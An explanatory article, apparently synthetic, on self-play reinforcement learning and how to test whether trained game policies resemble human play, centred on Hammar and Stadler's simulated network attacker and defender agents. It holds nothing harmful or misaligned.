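# Do strategies learned by self-play show human-like common sense? How to inspect a trained policy and compare it with human play

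## Self-play and the policies it produces

Self-play trains a computer program on a game by having it play against copies of itself. The program starts with random moves and, over many games, shifts towards the moves that won. It needs the rules and a way to score the result, but no examples of human play. Self-play programs now play Go and chess better than any person, and in several games their play has also looked familiar to people. Researchers have called such strategies sensible, expert-like or, in a study of agents that defend computer networks, common sense. How much weight these descriptions deserve depends partly on how the training works and what kind of strategy it produces.

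### Agent, reward, policy and value

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score. In the standard description, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent observes its environment, chooses actions and collects rewards, and is trained to maximize its expected total reward. Even a small game has all these parts, such as one in which two players take turns removing one or two counters from a shared pile and whoever takes the last counter wins.

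The agent is the program that makes one player's moves, and its opponent counts as part of the environment. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it comes only at the end. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "With four counters left, take one half the time and two half the time" is one line of a policy. ("Strategy" means the same thing here.) The value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from there on, if both sides keep to given policies. In this game the value is simply the chance of winning:

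| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the player about to move, both sides random | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| Value to the player about to move, both sides fully trained | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both copies start out random. With four counters left, taking one hands the opponent a pile of three, from which a random player wins a quarter of the time, so the agent wins three quarters of the time. Taking two wins only half the time. Over enough games, this difference leads the update to make taking one more likely. The opponent improves too, because it is a copy of the agent. Once both copies reliably take both of the last two counters, the player who faces a pile of three always loses. Training ends with the policy leaving its opponent a multiple of three, a rule a person might teach a child. A policy that has stopped changing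 materially, as this one has by then, is called a converged policy.

The agent must still choose a move when it faces three counters itself. Both moves lose against a trained opponent, so the reward no longer favors either one, and any preference the agent shows is left over from earlier in training.

### The training loop at full size

Go has far too many positions for a table, so a neural network supplies the policy and an estimate of the value. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes the loop that the company DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trained on no human games:

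1. A network starts with random weights. For any position it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The network plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move a search procedure runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue and arrives at a better choice than the network's own.
3. The program stores each position together with the search's choice and the final result of the game.
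4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to what the program stored.
5. The loop returns to step 2 with the new network.

Over three days this came to 4.9 million games, after which the program was stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo. Step 4 amounts to minimising a single quantity. In Murphy's account of AlphaZero, the later version that also plays chess, it is

L = (V − v)² − Σₐ P(a) log p(a)

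where v and p(a) are the network's value estimate and its probability for move a, and V and P(a) are the corresponding figures from the search. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's.

Search means looking ahead from the current position before moving. The policy directs the search to promising moves, so it considers fewer of them, and the value estimate substitutes for playing out the rest of the game, so the search doesn't have to look as far ahead. AlphaGo Zero searches both in training and in actual play. "The program's strategy" can therefore mean either the network alone or the network with search, and these can choose different moves in the same position. Anyone who compares such a program with people has to say which one they tested.

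An agent that plays a copy of itself also always faces an opponent of its own strength. Plaat credits much of the method's speed to this, because the problems start easy and get harder as the agent improves. But the agent may learn to beat only that one opponent. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes simulated robots that learned to wrestle and play football this way. Their policies fitted particular opponents so closely that they failed against new ones. The remedy was to draw each opponent from an opponent pool of earlier versions and separately trained policies.

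*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares schemes for drawing opponents from a pool of past policies. Some sample evenly from the whole history, and some from only a recent part of it. Others favour the opponents that are hardest for the current policy to beat.

### Equilibrium, and why a good policy may be random

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the counter game, two players who both leave a multiple of three whenever they can are in equilibrium. Neither needs to randomise, because nothing is hidden and the players take turns. For the same reason, a deterministic policy, which always makes the same move in the same position, can be as good as any other in chess and Go.

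Good play in rock-paper-scissors has to be random. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who always picks rock loses 1 per round to an opponent who has noticed. A player who picks rock half the time and the others a quarter each still loses 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round to an opponent who always picks paper. These losses measure the policy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent could gain compared with equilibrium play. Only picking each option with probability one third reduces exploitability to zero. Poker requires randomness for a similar reason, since a player who bets only on strong cards reveals a strong hand by betting.

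Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time only breaks even on average against someone who always picks rock, whereas most people would soon switch to paper.

### Going round in circles

Naive self-play, in which each version trains only against the one before it, cannot find the one-third policy in rock-paper-scissors if each version simply learns to beat its predecessor outright. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to the method's assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption holds when strategies rank from weak to strong, but not when they form a loop, which often happens in games where players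 move at the same time or hide information.

Smaller updates don't fix this. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) ran a standard learning rule against itself on rock-paper-scissors, starting near equilibrium with the first player choosing rock 40 per cent of the time. After two thousand small steps, that player chose rock 13.8 per cent of the time, and the pair's distance from equilibrium, by a standard measure of divergence, had grown from 0.036 to 1.2. The win rate against the current opponent would not have revealed the drift, because it stays flat as the two policies rotate together. Only a test against a best-responding opponent detects it.

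Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that a whole family of learning rules behaves this way. When these rules are set against each other in zero-sum games (where one side's gain is the other's loss), their strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started. The result assumes that the strategies change continuously. With steps of finite size, they tend to spiral outwards.

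In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy over the whole run does settle. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two learners play matching pennies, a two-option relative of rock-paper-scissors. At any moment, a learner's policy always makes the same choice, which is as exploitable as a policy can be, but after 20,000 steps the average is 50.25 per cent heads. A team that saves the last network of such a run may therefore be saving the wrong policy.

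### Where training settles

Self-play has its strongest guarantee in two-player zero-sum games with no hidden information, such as chess and Go, where Murphy notes that it provably converges to an equilibrium. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular network will reach equilibrium after a finite number of games, and people have found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, most proofs apply to the average of the policies produced during training. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the main self-play method behind poker programs, has such a guarantee for its average policy. Less has been proved about the last policy. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) derives last-policy convergence rates for one regret-matching learner and checks them on 240 random games, but in these games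 each side makes only a single, simultaneous choice, which makes them much simpler than poker.

Averaging is awkward with large neural networks, and Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP* that developers in practice keep the last network. The usual fix is a penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference policy, which damps the rotation. DeepNash, a program for the hidden-piece board game Stratego, uses a periodic snapshot of its own earlier policy as the reference. If the snapshot gets too old, the penalty pulls the policy back to something exploitable. This happened in 10 of Savcı's 40 runs with a snapshot refreshed every 200 updates, and in none of the 40 runs with a running average of the same mean age. Across the full range of settings, however, the two kinds of reference did about equally well.

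Another problem in cooperative games is that the starting point can determine which strategy training converges to. Suppose two partners each score 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If one partner chooses A with probability q, the other does better by choosing A when 3q > 1 − q, or q > 1/4. Learners that start above that threshold end up choosing A, and learners that start below it end up choosing B, even though both partners would score higher with A.

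Occasional mistakes can also change the outcome. In a game where hunting a stag together yields 4 each, hunting hare yields 3 whatever the partner does, and hunting the stag alone yields 1, Garrido-Merchán calculated that learners whose errors become rare spend 99.995 per cent of their time hunting hare. They favour the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistake over the one with the higher payoff. Outside these classes, with several players or partly opposed interests, there is no general guarantee that training settles at all.

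### Why likeness to people would be a finding

Imitation learning trains a policy on records of what people did. In its simplest form, the network predicts a person's move from the position, and training adjusts its weights to make the move the person actually made more probable. Because the policy is trained to imitate people, human-like play mainly shows that the training worked.

Self-play rewards an agent for winning, whether or not it plays like a person. If an agent that saw no human games still plays as people do, the similarity must have a cause other than copying. That cause may be the game itself. Any competent player of the counter game leaves multiples of three, so agreement there reveals little about the agent. Agreement is more informative when several policies would do equally well and the agent learns the one people use.

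Many well-known systems combine the two methods. The original AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it improved by reinforcement learning. Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned its first policy and its language from human games and refined them with self-play. Any human-like play in either system could come from the human games it learned from.

Designers can also steer a system towards familiar behaviour without showing it human games. OpenAI first rewarded its sumo-wrestling robots for standing and for staying near the centre of the ring, then phased out these rewards until only winning counted. The robots learned to tackle, duck and feint, although nobody had rewarded those moves directly. But their humanoid bodies and the early rewards for standing both narrowed the range of ways they could win.

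The answer matters to people who deal with such agents. A security team that lets one act on its network has to decide how far to trust it in untested situations. Drivers and teammates need to predict what an agent will do next, and will probably do so by imagining what a person would do. Go players already study AlphaGo's games for ideas, which is easier when the moves connect with something they know.

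## A case to test, network-defence agents said to show common sense

In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020), of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, trained an attacker and a defender against each other in a small simulated network, starting from random play. They inspected the trained policies and concluded that these "reflect common-sense knowledge and are similar to strategies of humans". Their game is simple enough to work through parts of it by hand, so it is a good case for checking how much evidence such a conclusion needs.

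### The game

The network has four nodes: the attacker's computer, the target the attacker wants to take over, and two nodes between them. Each node has four defence values, one for each type of attack, and a detection value. It also has four attack values, which start at 0. Every value runs from 0 to 9.

Each side makes one move per round. The attacker can scan a node it can see to reveal the node's defence values, or attack it with one of the four types, which adds 1 to the matching attack value. The defender can add 1 to one of a node's defence values or to its detection value.

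A node falls when an attack value exceeds the matching defence value, and the attacker can then see the node's neighbours. A defence value of 9 therefore holds for good, because attack values also stop at 9. If an attack doesn't bring the node down, the defender detects it with probability

p = detection value / (w + 1)

where w = 9 is the highest possible value. A detection value of 1 gives p = 0.1, and a detection value of 9 gives p = 0.9. Scanning carries no risk of detection. The attacker wins by taking the target, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1.

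The attacker begins without knowing the network's layout or weak spots. The defender sees the whole layout and every defence value, but not the attacks.

Hammar and Stadler set up three versions of the network, all with weak detection:

| Scenario | Defences at the start | Result when both sides learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Strong, with one weak spot in each node | Settled after about 1,000 iterations |
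| 2 | Strong, with a weak spot in only one of the two intermediate nodes | Settled after about 1,000 iterations |
| 3 | Weak everywhere | Oscillated, with growing swings |

### Training

The policies were neural networks that first chose a node and then what to do there, so they chose among 4 + 5 options instead of 20 combinations. The researchers trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared them with two baselines, which were PPO without the two-step choice and an older algorithm called REINFORCE. Each training run had 10,000 iterations of 2,000 game rounds, and the researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

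Each side first trained against a fixed opponent that followed a hand-written rule. The fixed defender always raised the lowest defence value in the network. The fixed attacker always added to the highest attack value on any node it could see. Against these opponents, the learners settled after about 500 iterations, and the two-step method did better than both baselines in all three scenarios.

In the second setting, both sides learned at once. The program kept a pool of opponents and added the current policies to it every 50 iterations. Training settled in scenarios 1 and 2 but not in scenario 3.

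### What the inspection found

Against the fixed defender, the learned attack policies were deterministic. They scanned a neighbouring node and then exploited the weakness the scan revealed. Hammar and Stadler illustrate this with a four-step game in which the attacker scans an intermediate node, attacks its weak spot, scans the target from there and attacks it.

Against the fixed attacker, the learned defence policies were mostly deterministic. They hardened the target, patched weak spots across the network, and defended nodes where the attacker was likely to strike next.

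When both sides learned, the policies became random, with several actions each having a substantial probability in a given situation. Hammar and Stadler explain that an opponent that adapts can exploit a predictable policy, as in rock-paper-scissors. They describe the attack policies as a mix of scanning and targeted exploits, and the defence policies as a mix of identifying threats and forecasting attacks. They write that, "apart from being stochastic", the converged policies resemble those of humans.

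### What the claim rests on

The study had no human players and used no records of human attacks or defences. It also had no coding scheme, which would have given independent judges written criteria for labelling a game as, say, "scan, then exploit". Hammar and Stadler judged the likeness to people themselves after looking at the policies. They don't report how many games or seeds showed each pattern, so a reader can't tell whether the illustrated game is typical.

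A comparison with human play would have been feasible, because the released code, *gym-idsgame*, includes a manual mode in which a person can take the defender's place.

In their conclusion, Hammar and Stadler support the claim of common sense with the illustrated four-step game. The attacker in that game had trained against a defender that follows a fixed rule, so the example is evidence about reinforcement learning against a scripted opponent, not about self-play. They describe the policies that came out of self-play only briefly, in words.

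Scenario 3 provides no such evidence, because the claim is about converged policies and training there never converged. Even in scenarios 1 and 2, the sign of convergence was a steady win rate, which doesn't rule out cycling.

Some descriptions of the defender credit it with more skill than the game requires. "Identifying" threats implies that the defender has to discover them, but it sees every defence value from the first round. The fixed defender also patches the weakest spot, using a one-line rule, so we learn little about what the trained network has learned from being told that it does the same. Hardening the target also has a simple explanation, because the attacker can't win anywhere else.

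Forecasting the next attack is the most interesting of the reported skills, because the defender can't see attacks in progress. Its difficulty depends on the network's layout. In scenario 2, only one intermediate node has a weak spot, so there is one obvious route to the target. In scenario 3, the attacker can take any route, which Hammar and Stadler blame for the large differences between their runs against the fixed attacker.

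The researchers stress that the agents had no prior knowledge. The agents had to learn when to use each move, but the researchers chose which moves were available. Scanning was one of their additions to earlier models of the same kind, and without it no agent could have learned to scan first. The researchers also shuffled the defence values before each run to prevent overfitting. An attacker that always faced the same layout could have memorised the weak spot and skipped the scan.

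### Scanning or guessing: a worked example

A simplified version of the game shows how strongly the rules favour scanning. The numbers are made up for the example and are not results from the study. Suppose the attacker faces one node, and exactly one of the four attack types brings it down immediately. The other three fail, and the defender detects each failed attack with probability 0.1. The defender makes no other moves.

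An attacker that scans first spends one round scanning and one attacking. It takes the node in 2 rounds and runs no risk.

An attacker that guesses, without repeating a type, is equally likely to find the right one on its first, second, third or fourth try. Leaving detection aside, it needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 rounds on average. Before succeeding it makes 0, 1, 2 or 3 failed attacks, so its chance of escaping detection is

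(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) / 4 ≈ 0.86

and the defender catches it about 14 per cent of the time. Guessing is therefore both slower and riskier. To reach the target the attacker has to take two nodes in a row, which raises the guesser's risk to about 26 per cent, while an attacker that scans both nodes still runs none.

The gap widens if the example moves closer to the real game. In their talk on the study, Hammar and Stadler show a node with defence values of 1, 9, 9 and 8 and a detection value of 1. Its weak spot takes two hits, and the first counts as a failed attack. A guesser now has to try each type twice before moving on to the next:

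| One node, stipulated rules | Scan first | Guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak spot falls to one hit | 2 rounds, no risk | 2.5 rounds, 14% detected |
| Weak spot takes two hits | 3 rounds, 10% detected | 5 rounds, 33% detected |

In the real game the extra rounds cost more than time, since each one gives the defender another move.

Any method that is good at winning should end up scanning first, whether or not it resembles a person, just as it should learn to leave multiples of three in the counter game. Different rules could reverse the preference. In the one-hit version, guessing would be safer if scanning itself exposed the attacker more than 14 per cent of the time. This is plausible because scans of real networks can set off alarms. Hammar and Stadler later built a more realistic network in which one kind of scan triggered so many more alerts than another that they used the two to represent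 a noisy and a stealthy attacker.

The calculation doesn't show that the trained attackers scanned for this reason, and it doesn't cover the defender's policies or how both sides randomised.

### A fair reading

The remark about common sense is a small part of the paper. Its main claims are that self-play can find effective strategies in a security game without experts writing them, and that the two-step method beats the two baselines. Hammar and Stadler say that the network is small and simple and that training failed to converge in one scenario. The closing slide of their talk lists stable convergence, the amount of training data needed and generalisation as open problems, but doesn't repeat the common-sense claim.

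The claim is an informed impression. Two people who know network security looked at policies trained from random play and recognised good practice: look before attacking, protect what matters most, fix known weaknesses. A professional would regard these habits as common sense, and there is no reason to doubt that the researchers recognised them. That nobody had to program them in is also somewhat interesting. "Similar to strategies of humans" is a stronger claim, because it compares the policies with human strategies and the researchers observed only the policies.

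### Later work: comparing policies with a mathematical solution

Hammar and Stadler's next study, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), used a different standard. It reduced the defender's problem to a single decision, when to block all outside access to a network. Blocking ends any intrusion but also cuts off legitimate users. This is an optimal stopping problem, and mathematicians can often work out the form of the best policy for such problems without computing it in full.

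The defender can't see whether an intruder is inside. Every 30 seconds it receives counts of security alerts and login attempts, from which one can in principle calculate b, the probability that an intrusion has begun. Blocking scores 100 during an intrusion and −100 before one. Each step of waiting scores 10 for keeping the service running, minus 100 if an intrusion is under way. The argument then has three steps:

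1. Blocking now is worth 100b − 100(1 − b) = 200b − 100 on average, which is a straight line in b.
2. The value of the best possible play is a convex function of b (it never bends downwards) and never lies below that line. Such a function can touch the line only along one unbroken interval, so the values of b at which blocking is best form a single interval.
3. When b = 1, blocking scores 100. Waiting scores −90 now and at most 100 later, so blocking is best and the interval extends all the way to 1.

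An optimal policy therefore waits while b is below a threshold and blocks once b reaches it. In a toy version small enough to solve exactly, the threshold is 0.357.

Hammar and Stadler then trained a PPO network that was free to learn any rule. It received running totals of alerts and logins, but not b. They plotted its probability of blocking against the number of alerts and found a soft threshold at about 130, above which the network blocked with high probability. The threshold was higher against the noisy attacker than against the stealthy one. Blocking at the first alert, which might also seem like common sense, was too early in 80 per cent of episodes.

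This inspection could have failed if, for example, the network had blocked at 80 alerts and waited at 200, which would have conflicted with the predicted shape. It is hard to say what finding would have conflicted with the claim that the policy "reflects common-sense knowledge". The authors draw a similar contrast when they list their 2020 study among earlier work that does not analyse how the learned policies relate to the optimal one.

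The check still has gaps. The two thresholds match in shape, but the network's is in alerts and the theorem's is in b, so their values can't be compared directly. The researchers judged how close the network came to the best timing by comparing it with an ideal defender that knows when the intrusion starts, and they show four sample episodes. The attacker also followed a fixed script, so this was not self-play.

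In their next papers, the threshold became part of the design. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, gave the defender several actions of increasing severity and proved that, under a condition on how alerts relate to intrusions, each has its own threshold. A defender with more actions left should act on weaker suspicion. Their new learning algorithm considers only policies of the form

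probability of acting = 1 / (1 + [b(1 − α) / (α(1 − b))]⁻²⁰)

where α is the threshold. With α at 0.5, this gives 0.0003 when b is 0.4 and 0.9997 when b is 0.6. Training can only move α, so finding a threshold in the result is no discovery. What one can still test is how well the policy performs, and it came close to the ideal defender.

Hammar and Stadler (2023) returned to self-play in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, letting the attacker learn as well. They estimated exploitability, which the 2020 study had not done, and it fell to small values over four training runs. The theory also predicts that the attacker will hold off while the defender is likely to act, and break off an intrusion when the defender becomes likely to act. The learned attack strategies followed this pattern, though the researchers had again built thresholds into the learner.

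A precise prediction also lets readers catch mistakes. According to the theorem, the defender should be more likely to act the more actions it has left, but the 2023 paper describes the opposite pattern and presents it as what the theorem predicts. The 2023 abstract also said that optimal strategies have threshold properties. A later version, *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Response Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2025), says this of best responses instead, which is more exact because an equilibrium strategy may mix several thresholds at random.

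Hammar and Stadler (2022) also built a tool for examining policies case by case, described in *A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies*. Like a software debugger, it lets a user step through an episode, stop at any point and read the probabilities, including in edge cases that a single illustrated game would miss.

These studies all compare the trained policies with an optimum or with simple automatic rules, including those of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program. A security engineer might well wait for strong suspicion before acting, as the trained policies do, but none of the studies tested this by having an engineer play the defender.

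## Deciding what common sense and similarity are to mean

Hammar and Stadler wrote that their policies reflect common-sense knowledge, but they did not define common sense or say which people the policies resemble and in what respect. Once someone specifies all three, an experiment can contradict the claim.

Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020) that AI researchers have mostly tested common sense through language, and trace this habit to John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). For McCarthy, a program has common sense if it works out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. Given that a shop shuts at six and that it is now seven, the program should conclude that the shop is shut.

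This definition fits a self-play policy badly, because nobody tells the policy anything in sentences and it turns positions into moves without producing conclusions that one could check. People who call such a policy sensible usually mean that it shows expert wisdom, everyday shared knowledge or physical common sense, and each of these needs its own test.

### Expert wisdom

Expert wisdom is what people in a field regard as obviously sound practice. They learn it through training and experience, so outsiders may not share it. For example, chess players learn to bring out their pieces before attacking, and network engineers learn to fix known weaknesses.

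One can test for common sense by asking practitioners to list sound practices before they see the agent play, then counting how often the policy follows each one. The claim that the policy has common sense fails if it ignores the practices where they apply, or if the practice that impressed the researchers isn't on the list. Practitioners write the list first because almost any successful move looks wise in hindsight.

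Expert opinion also changes, sometimes because of a self-play program. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM developed in the early 1990s. After certain opening rolls, it separated its two rearmost pieces, while experts favoured a riskier move. Later computer analysis supported the program's choice, which is now standard. The same moves would have failed a test of agreement with experts in 1992 but would pass one today. A claim that an agent shares expert opinion therefore needs a date and a named group of experts, and an agent that fails the test may be playing better than they do.

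### Everyday shared knowledge

Everyday shared knowledge consists of beliefs that most people hold and expect others to hold. The idea comes from sociology, and Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts developed a way to measure it in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They collected 4,407 statements from sources such as news articles, aphorisms, campaign emails and databases of everyday facts. They then asked 2,046 people in the United States to rate 50 statements each, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

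Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, give the formula with a worked example. If p is the share of people who agree with a statement, then

consensus c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

awareness a = the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view

score m = √(c × a)

Of 22 people who saw "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree. That gives c = 0.73, a = 0.95 and m = 0.83. The consensus formula is strict, since a three-to-one majority scores only 0.5. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 people agreed, which gives a consensus of 0.14. A statement that everyone rejects has a consensus of 1, because people share the belief that it is false.

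Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest, but people shared fewer beliefs than the phrase "common sense" suggests. *Commonsensicality*, an account from Watts's own laboratory, CSSLab, describes how the researchers used a statistical model to predict the answers people had not given, then searched for groups who agreed on the same statements. Most groups contained few people or few statements. Liu's (2024) slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, report that in a sample of 50 statements, about 8 per cent of people shared the same views on a quarter of them, and almost nobody did on half. These figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement. Researchers who recognise an agent's play as common sense therefore can't assume that other people would too.

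Video games rely heavily on this kind of knowledge. Canaan and colleagues point out that human players expect dragons to be dangerous, coins to be worth collecting and bombs to break cracked walls. To test an agent, one could first ask players the two survey questions about the statement "A cracked wall is the best place to use a bomb". If the statement scores high, one would then check where the agent uses its bombs.

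An agent might learn to bomb cracked walls only because the game rewards it. A better test would use a game in which cracks are purely decorative during training. People would still try the cracked walls first, but an agent trained only by self-play would have no reason to. If it showed no preference, that would be evidence against its sharing the everyday belief that cracked walls are weaker.

### Physical common sense

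Shanahan and colleagues set language aside and look for the foundations of common sense in a general understanding of objects, space and causes, which many animals have to some degree. This understanding includes the principle that a solid object cannot pass through a solid surface, which explains why a squirrel has to crack a nut and why a cup can carry seeds. Someone who understands the principle can apply it to containers they have never seen.

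In one example game, an agent in a simulated room scores by touching green spheres. A sphere goes into one of three cups, and the cups then change places. An agent that understands hidden objects should go to the cup holding the sphere, even if it has never seen that kind of cup before. If it succeeds only with the cups used in training, that would be evidence against such understanding.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that an agent's good performance on tasks it was trained on shows very little about common sense, just as a squirrel's skill at cracking nuts doesn't show that it understands containers. They count only success on new tasks, on the first attempt or within a few attempts, without further training. Like McCarthy, they require a program with common sense to go beyond what it was given.

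This sense hardly applies to chess, Go or the network game, where the agent deals with no physical objects. A network attacker moves only between neighbouring nodes because the rules allow nothing else.

### Levels of likeness

Two players can be alike in some respects and not in others:

| Level | What one compares |
| --- | --- |
| Results | How often each player wins, and against whom |
| Single moves | Whether they choose the same move in the same position |
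| Spread of moves | How often each option comes up when many people, or many runs, face the same position |
| Mistakes | Where and how they go wrong |
| Internal concepts | Which features of the position they represent, such as a threat to the king |
| Method of deciding | Whether they recognise a good move or look ahead, and how far |
| New situations | What they do when the rules, board or opponent change |

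A chess program can match a person's results without playing similar moves. Programs are far too strong for most people, so developers weaken them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search. This can lower a program's results to an amateur's level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether it also makes the moves more like an amateur's. They used 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, each with a different search depth, to predict moves in games from the website Lichess. The stronger versions predicted better for players of almost every skill level, including fairly weak ones. Weakening Stockfish until its results match an amateur's therefore tends to make its moves less like the amateur's.

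McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested Leela, an open-source program that learned by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. Chess commentators had described the style of both programs as "human", and Leela did match human moves better than the depth-limited versions of Stockfish, even though human experts had written Stockfish's rules for judging positions. But each version of Leela matched the moves of players at all skill levels about equally often, and stopping its training early did not turn it into a model of weaker players.

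A made-up position illustrates the other levels. Of 100 amateurs, 60 capture a pawn, 38 castle and 2 leave their queen where the opponent can take it. One program always captures the pawn. Another plays the three moves in the same proportions as the amateurs. Move-matching accuracy counts only a program's most probable move, so both programs score 60 per cent. A third program captures the pawn 61 per cent of the time and castles 39 per cent, which is close to the amateurs' proportions, but it never makes the mistake of leaving its queen to be taken.

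A program that loses its queen as often as people do may lose it for a different reason. For example, a person might overlook a distant bishop, while the program might stop its search one move too early. Even if the program represents the bishop's threat, it may choose its move by running thousands of simulations, whereas a person considers a handful of continuations. Two players who both move by quick recognition may also respond differently when the game changes. Canaan and colleagues note that people expect a Go champion to cope with a board of a different size or be able to lose on purpose, but most game-learning programs can't do either without more training.

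This list is incomplete. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) also counts how long a player thinks and when they resign as parts of human-like play. Its authors knew of no earlier chess program that modelled either.

### Choosing the people

The human baseline is the named group of people, playing under stated conditions, that the agent is compared with. Skill matters a great deal in choosing this group. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions of the program Maia, each on games by human players from one narrow band of ratings. Each version predicted moves most accurately for players rated near its own band, so playing like a beginner and playing like a strong amateur are different targets.

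Testing both novices and experts is often useful. If an agent resembles experts much more than novices, it may have found something that people learn only with practice. If it resembles both equally, the game may leave little room to play differently.

The baseline should also consist of real people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Working engineers, for example, may not patch every weakness in order of importance, as a textbook defender does.

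Another choice is whether to compare the policy with an individual or a population. Hammar and Stadler treated randomness as something that set their self-play policies apart from people, but whether it does depends on which comparison is made. If half of all engineers always harden the target first and the other half always patch the weakest node, each engineer is predictable, but the group's choices look random. A policy that does each half the time would resemble the group but not any single engineer.

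People also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement to expect from an agent. When Nguyen and colleagues split their human raters into random halves and scored every statement separately in each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of 35 language models, the closest had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, which looks considerably better compared with 0.60 than with 1.

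Individuals varied so much that Nguyen and colleagues rejected the idea of a single level of human performance. Instead, they reported the share of people each model outscored, and the highest-ranked model outscored 64.5 per cent. Researchers studying a game can likewise report where the agent ranks among human players.

### Giving both sides the same conditions

A difference in play may come from what the players can see or how fast they can act. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, could at first see every uncovered part of the map at once, while human players have to move a camera around it. Canaan and colleagues report that the developers later made the program control a camera too. It then lost a live match to a professional it had beaten before, though one match is not enough to show that the camera was the reason.

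OpenAI gave its agents for the team game Dota 2 a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. The agents still interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. They also received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight automatically, whereas a person has to click on each unit to see them. A delay alone doesn't equalise reaction speed if one side has to spend time gathering information that the other receives automatically.

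Thinking time is harder to equalise. Canaan and colleagues consider comparing the energy each side uses, but it is hard to tell how much of a person's energy goes into the game. Comparing the number of positions examined tends to favour computers heavily. A practical solution is to test the agent with several amounts of search, including none, and report its similarity to human play for each. In the human data, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, because people short of time may move almost at random.

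Humans and machines also differ in experience, emotion and general knowledge. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only an artificial system essentially equivalent to a human could compete on completely fair terms. This is a strong objection to using games to decide whether a machine has human-level intelligence, but a claim of similarity only requires removing the differences that could explain the particular result.

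Slowing an agent to human reflexes to equalise the comparison also removes the strategies that only a fast player can use, so some of its similarity to people will come from the limit. Testing the agent with and without the limit shows how much.

### Performance and competence

Even under equal conditions, behaviour can misrepresent what a player has learned. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about gravity, but their poor motor control hides this knowledge when they drop their toys.

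Removing such obstacles can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language, in case only its vocal tract kept it from speaking. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer:

- Limit the machine as people are limited. In one image-recognition study, researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks and then altered pictures until the networks misread them. People who saw the altered pictures briefly misread them too.
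- Limit people as the machine is limited. A network that labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" has to pick from a fixed list, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the network more often than chance.
- Give each a task that suits it, even if the tasks then differ. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning use water for rodents and stickers for children.

In games, the last point applies to what the players want. An agent trained on the counter game has no reason to prefer either move when it faces three counters, so an odd choice there is not evidence about its competence. A person might take one counter, hoping that the opponent will mistakenly take only one of the remaining two. Researchers should compare the agent with people only in positions where the choice affects the result, or pay the human players only for winning.

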